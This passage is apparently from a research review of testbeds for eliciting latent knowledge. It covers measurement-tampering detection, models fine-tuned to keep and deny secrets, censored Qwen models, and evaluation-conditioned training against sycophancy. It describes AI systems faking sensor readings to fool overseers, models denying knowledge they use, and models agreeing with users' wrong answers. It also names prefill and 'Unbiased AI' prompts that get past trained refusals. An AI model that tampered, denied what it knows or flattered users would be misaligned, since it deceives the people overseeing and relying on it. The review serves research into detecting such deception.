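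| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of test cases | No method did better than the baselines |

The method that did best on the first three datasets uses conflicting measurements. If measurements in the vault show a diamond's hardness but not its shine, something has probably interfered. The method trains a probe to separate such cases from trusted ones, then applies the probe to cases where all the measurements are positive. On the diamond data, the probe ranked a real positive above a fake one 93 percent of the time.

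Another method scored 0.91 by training a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes would look less like trusted positives than real successes would. A third, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89. It trains the model further but leaves out the combined label for untrusted cases where every measurement is positive, because tampering may have made those labels false.

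Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods nearly match a probe trained on the truth, and in another that none comes close. The evidence is clearer that the detectors weren't just memorizing particular tricks, because they did about as well on kinds of actions left out of the training data.

Ground-truth labels played a smaller part here than in most weak-to-strong experiments. The team tuned its methods to predict the measurements well. It used ground-truth labels for the untrusted cases to score the methods, to train comparison models, and to decide which methods to feature in the main paper. Selecting methods this way may slightly inflate their reported scores.

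### Why tampering may be easier to detect than other things

Roger and colleagues argue that tampering has two features that could make it notably easier to detect than arbitrary knowledge is to elicit. One is that failed attempts may leave evidence. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will conflict. When an honest plan fails, the measurements are usually all negative, so they agree. A predictor trained on many such cases might therefore represent a tampering attempt as something that could have left evidence, even when the attempt succeeded.

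The other feature is the reason the measurements agree. Normally they are all positive because the diamond is there, but after successful tampering it is because the tampering has made each one look right. If the predictor infers whether the diamond is there and uses that to predict all the measurements, a method could look for this shared step in trusted cases and check whether it also explains the agreement in a new case.

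They call this argument speculative and give several reasons it might fail. Some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they go wrong. The predictor might handle complicated plans by a different internal route, and then the step found in trusted cases would be missing from honest plans too. A detector might also confuse a case where an AI system protected the cameras from a hacker with one where the hacker succeeded.

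The two datasets with the weakest results don't have the first feature. A wrong program can pass some tests and fail others even if nobody tampered with the tests, so conflicting results don't indicate tampering. This fits the argument, but the function-correctness task was also much harder for the models to learn, which could explain the weaker result instead.

Even if the argument is right, detecting tampering would solve only part of ELK. Suppose a plan leaves the diamond in place but weakens the vault's foundations in a way that no sensor is meant to record. The plan hasn't tampered with any measurement, but the owner would still want the reporter to mention the damage.

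One variant of the stories dataset produced something very like a human simulator. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe based on conflicting measurements then stopped working, presumably because it had learned whether an overseer would notice tampering rather than whether it had happened. Training the whole model on the same evidence, without first training it to predict the measurements, worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. This suggests a reporter can fail because of what its predictor has learned to treat as important.

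It is less certain that the diamond model knew what had happened to the diamond. The team designed the data so that predicting the measurements should require working this out, but they had no simple test to confirm that the model did. The methods did about as well when the team replaced Python's keywords and many other common words with random letters, so the models may have relied mostly on patterns in the generated data and very little on an understanding of code. Also, no AI system in these experiments was trying to avoid detection, as the vault's search procedure in effect does.

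### Models that keep a secret

Later testbeds replaced faked sensors with models that withhold knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. A smaller auditor model then tries to discover the secret.

| Family | Secret | How the model gets it | Auditor's task |
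|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | It infers the word from examples of hints | Guess the word once |
| Side constraint | An instruction, such as to reply in Polish | The prompt contains it in an encoded form | Guess the instruction, with five attempts |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | It infers this from examples of advice | Choose between the two |

This design lets researchers check a model's knowledge separately from its denial. For example, on questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, the user-gender models did about as well as the original model did with the gender written in the prompt. If such a model then denies knowing the gender, its own behaviour contradicts the denial.

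The side-constraint family also reproduces one way people and an AI system can differ in what they know. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams laser scans to an operator who can't interpret them. Both receive the same data, but the drone may have a much better idea of the shapes around it. Cywiński and colleagues similarly chose an auditor that couldn't decode the instruction.

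The most effective way to get the secret was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well. Both methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the side-constraint and user-gender models, but did much worse with the Taboo models, whose training had strongly suppressed the secret word.

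Methods that read the model's internal activations generally helped the auditor too, though less. One likely reason is that a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves little for these methods to read. In an earlier version of the study, they had looked unrealistically good on the Taboo models because the training data was so narrow that it biased the activations towards the secret. As with the names Alice and Bob, the way the researchers built the models had accidentally made detection easier. The methods' advantage shrank after the team mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat.

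Success with these models is weak evidence that a method would work on a human simulator. The secret-keeping models have learned not to say something when they speak as the assistant, and researchers can get around that habit by writing the beginning of the reply themselves. The vault's reporter may have no such habit, and a human simulator would probably complete the reply with what a viewer would believe.

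### Models that developers trained to censor

Secrets that researchers fine-tune into a model may also be unlike anything that arises in ordinary development. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) therefore used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often refuse or make false statements when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly.

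The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. The facts come from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, and another model checked them. The evidence that the Qwen models know these facts is weaker than the evidence that the secret-keeping models know their secrets. A Qwen model that answers a question correctly on some attempts probably knows that answer, but it may never have learned other facts on the list.

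Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably: giving the model plain text to continue instead of a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers to other questions, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated topics. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. None of them eliminated false answers. When asked to judge whether its own responses were false, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one.

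The most effective plain-text prompt for the larger Qwen model shows a "Chinese AI" refusing to answer and an analyst commenting that a more objective AI would have answered differently. It ends just before an "Unbiased AI" speaks, and the model writes that AI's answer. This works because many people have written truthfully about these events, whereas nobody could have done so about a fake diamond that fooled every observer.

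Using these models avoids the need for an artificial secret. However, Casademunt and colleagues can score the models only because other people and other AI systems already report the facts freely.

### Telling the model how good the supervision is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, take a different approach, motivated partly by ELK. Each training example describes the evaluator who judged it, including that evaluator's faults. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model learns how answers depend on the evaluator and extends the pattern to this better one.

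In the vault example, training examples might include how many cameras the evaluator saw, such as one, two, or ten. The owner would then ask about a new plan and tell the model that the evaluator had seen everything that happened in the room. A model that accepted this would have to use its own knowledge of the room to predict the evaluator's answer. A human simulator, which predicts what an evaluator would say, would therefore give the true answer.

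Harris and colleagues ran two small experiments. In one, they trained Llama 3.1 on political articles with progressive or conservative slants, each labelled with its slant. When the model was prompted for an unbiased perspective, which had never appeared as a label, 64.8 percent of the paired responses were even-handed. Training on the same articles without labels gave 49.8 percent, and training with shuffled labels gave 49.4 percent. The model scored 82.0 percent before this training, so the labels limited the damage from biased data but didn't improve on the original model. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, which could have inflated the scores.

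The other experiment is closer to ELK because the answers are facts. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5 marks it correct or incorrect. If the user's answer is wrong, the reward is 1 for marking it incorrect and $s$ for marking it correct, where $s$ is how easily flattery sways the evaluator. The prompt gives $s$ as a percentage of its maximum, 1.5. Training used values from 33 to 100 percent, and the test used 0 percent.

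| Training | Mistaken agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

About half of the proposed answers were wrong, and the figures for the untrained model add up to 100 percent, so mistaken agreement is apparently measured as a share of all the problems. On that reading, the untrained model accepted nearly every wrong answer. Training with correct labels cut mistaken agreement by more than half on average, but three of the nine runs kept agreeing with the user. The other six learned to respond strongly to the label.

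The reward makes this test easier than it first appears. Correcting the user earns a higher reward than agreeing whenever $s$ is below 1, a threshold that corresponds to a label of 67 percent. Since the labels were spread evenly between 33 and 100 percent, honesty already earned the higher reward in half of the training cases, and the label identified which half. Without the label, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it. The average reward therefore favoured neither response, and the unlabelled model barely changed.

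So the labels restored a distinction that averaging had removed, and the model extended it from 33 percent to 0. In the vault, no level of supervision in the training data would reward the reporter for revealing a fake that nobody could detect. The method would have to extend a pattern to a kind of case in which the honest answer had never earned the higher reward.

The experimenter also relied on known correct answers more than the vault's owner could. The reward depended on whether the user's answer was correct, and the team chose among checkpoints by testing them at a level of suggestibility left out of training. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might ignore a description of an evaluator who couldn't exist and answer as it would for real evaluators. They expect it to take such descriptions somewhat seriously, but are uncertain.

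### The testbeds against the four differences

The table shows how far each testbed removes each of the four differences. "Partly removed" under ground-truth labels means that the experimenter keeps the truth about the target cases out of training but uses it to tune or select methods.

| Testbed | Ground-truth labels | Test cases like training cases | Classification with known answers | No separate predictor | New artificial feature |
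|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Kept | Removed | Kept | Partly removed | A name decides which rule the model follows |
| Measurement tampering | Partly removed | Removed | Kept | Removed | Researchers or GPT-4 wrote the tampering |
| Secret-keeping models | Partly removed | Kept | Partly removed | Kept | Fine-tuning installs the secret and the denial |
| Censored models | Partly removed | Partly removed | Partly removed | Kept | A second model decides which facts count as true |
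| Evaluation-Conditioned Training | Kept | Partly removed | Partly removed | Kept | Every example has an accurate description of its evaluator |

Quirky models get "partly removed" for the predictor because the probe is separate from a fixed model, but that model was trained to give answers rather than forecast observations. Secret-keeping and censored models get "partly removed" for classification because many of the answers are open-ended. Evaluation-Conditioned Training gets the same rating for classification because the model writes articles in one of its two experiments. Its test cases differ from its training cases mainly in the description of the evaluator.

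No testbed removes all four differences. The measurement tampering datasets come closest, since they have a real predictor and reliable labels only for the easier cases. Quirky models provide better evidence that the model still represents the truth when it gives a wrong answer. An experimenter could combine the two designs by training a larger model to forecast the vault's measurements, confirming with a probe that the model tracks the diamond, and then training a reporter only on cases that people judge correctly from the measurements.

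Even that experiment would need ground-truth labels and known answers, and none of the testbeds fully removes this need. In the definition of ELK that Friedl and colleagues give, the training objective may depend only on things the developers can observe. A researcher can follow that rule while training the reporter, but still has to look at the hidden outcome to score the reporter.

The known answers also have to be in terms people understand. The diamond in the Python programs is an object the programmers defined and named, and the secret word is an ordinary English noun. None of these testbeds includes a predictor that represents the outcome in concepts unlike ours, so none tests whether a reporter could translate those concepts.
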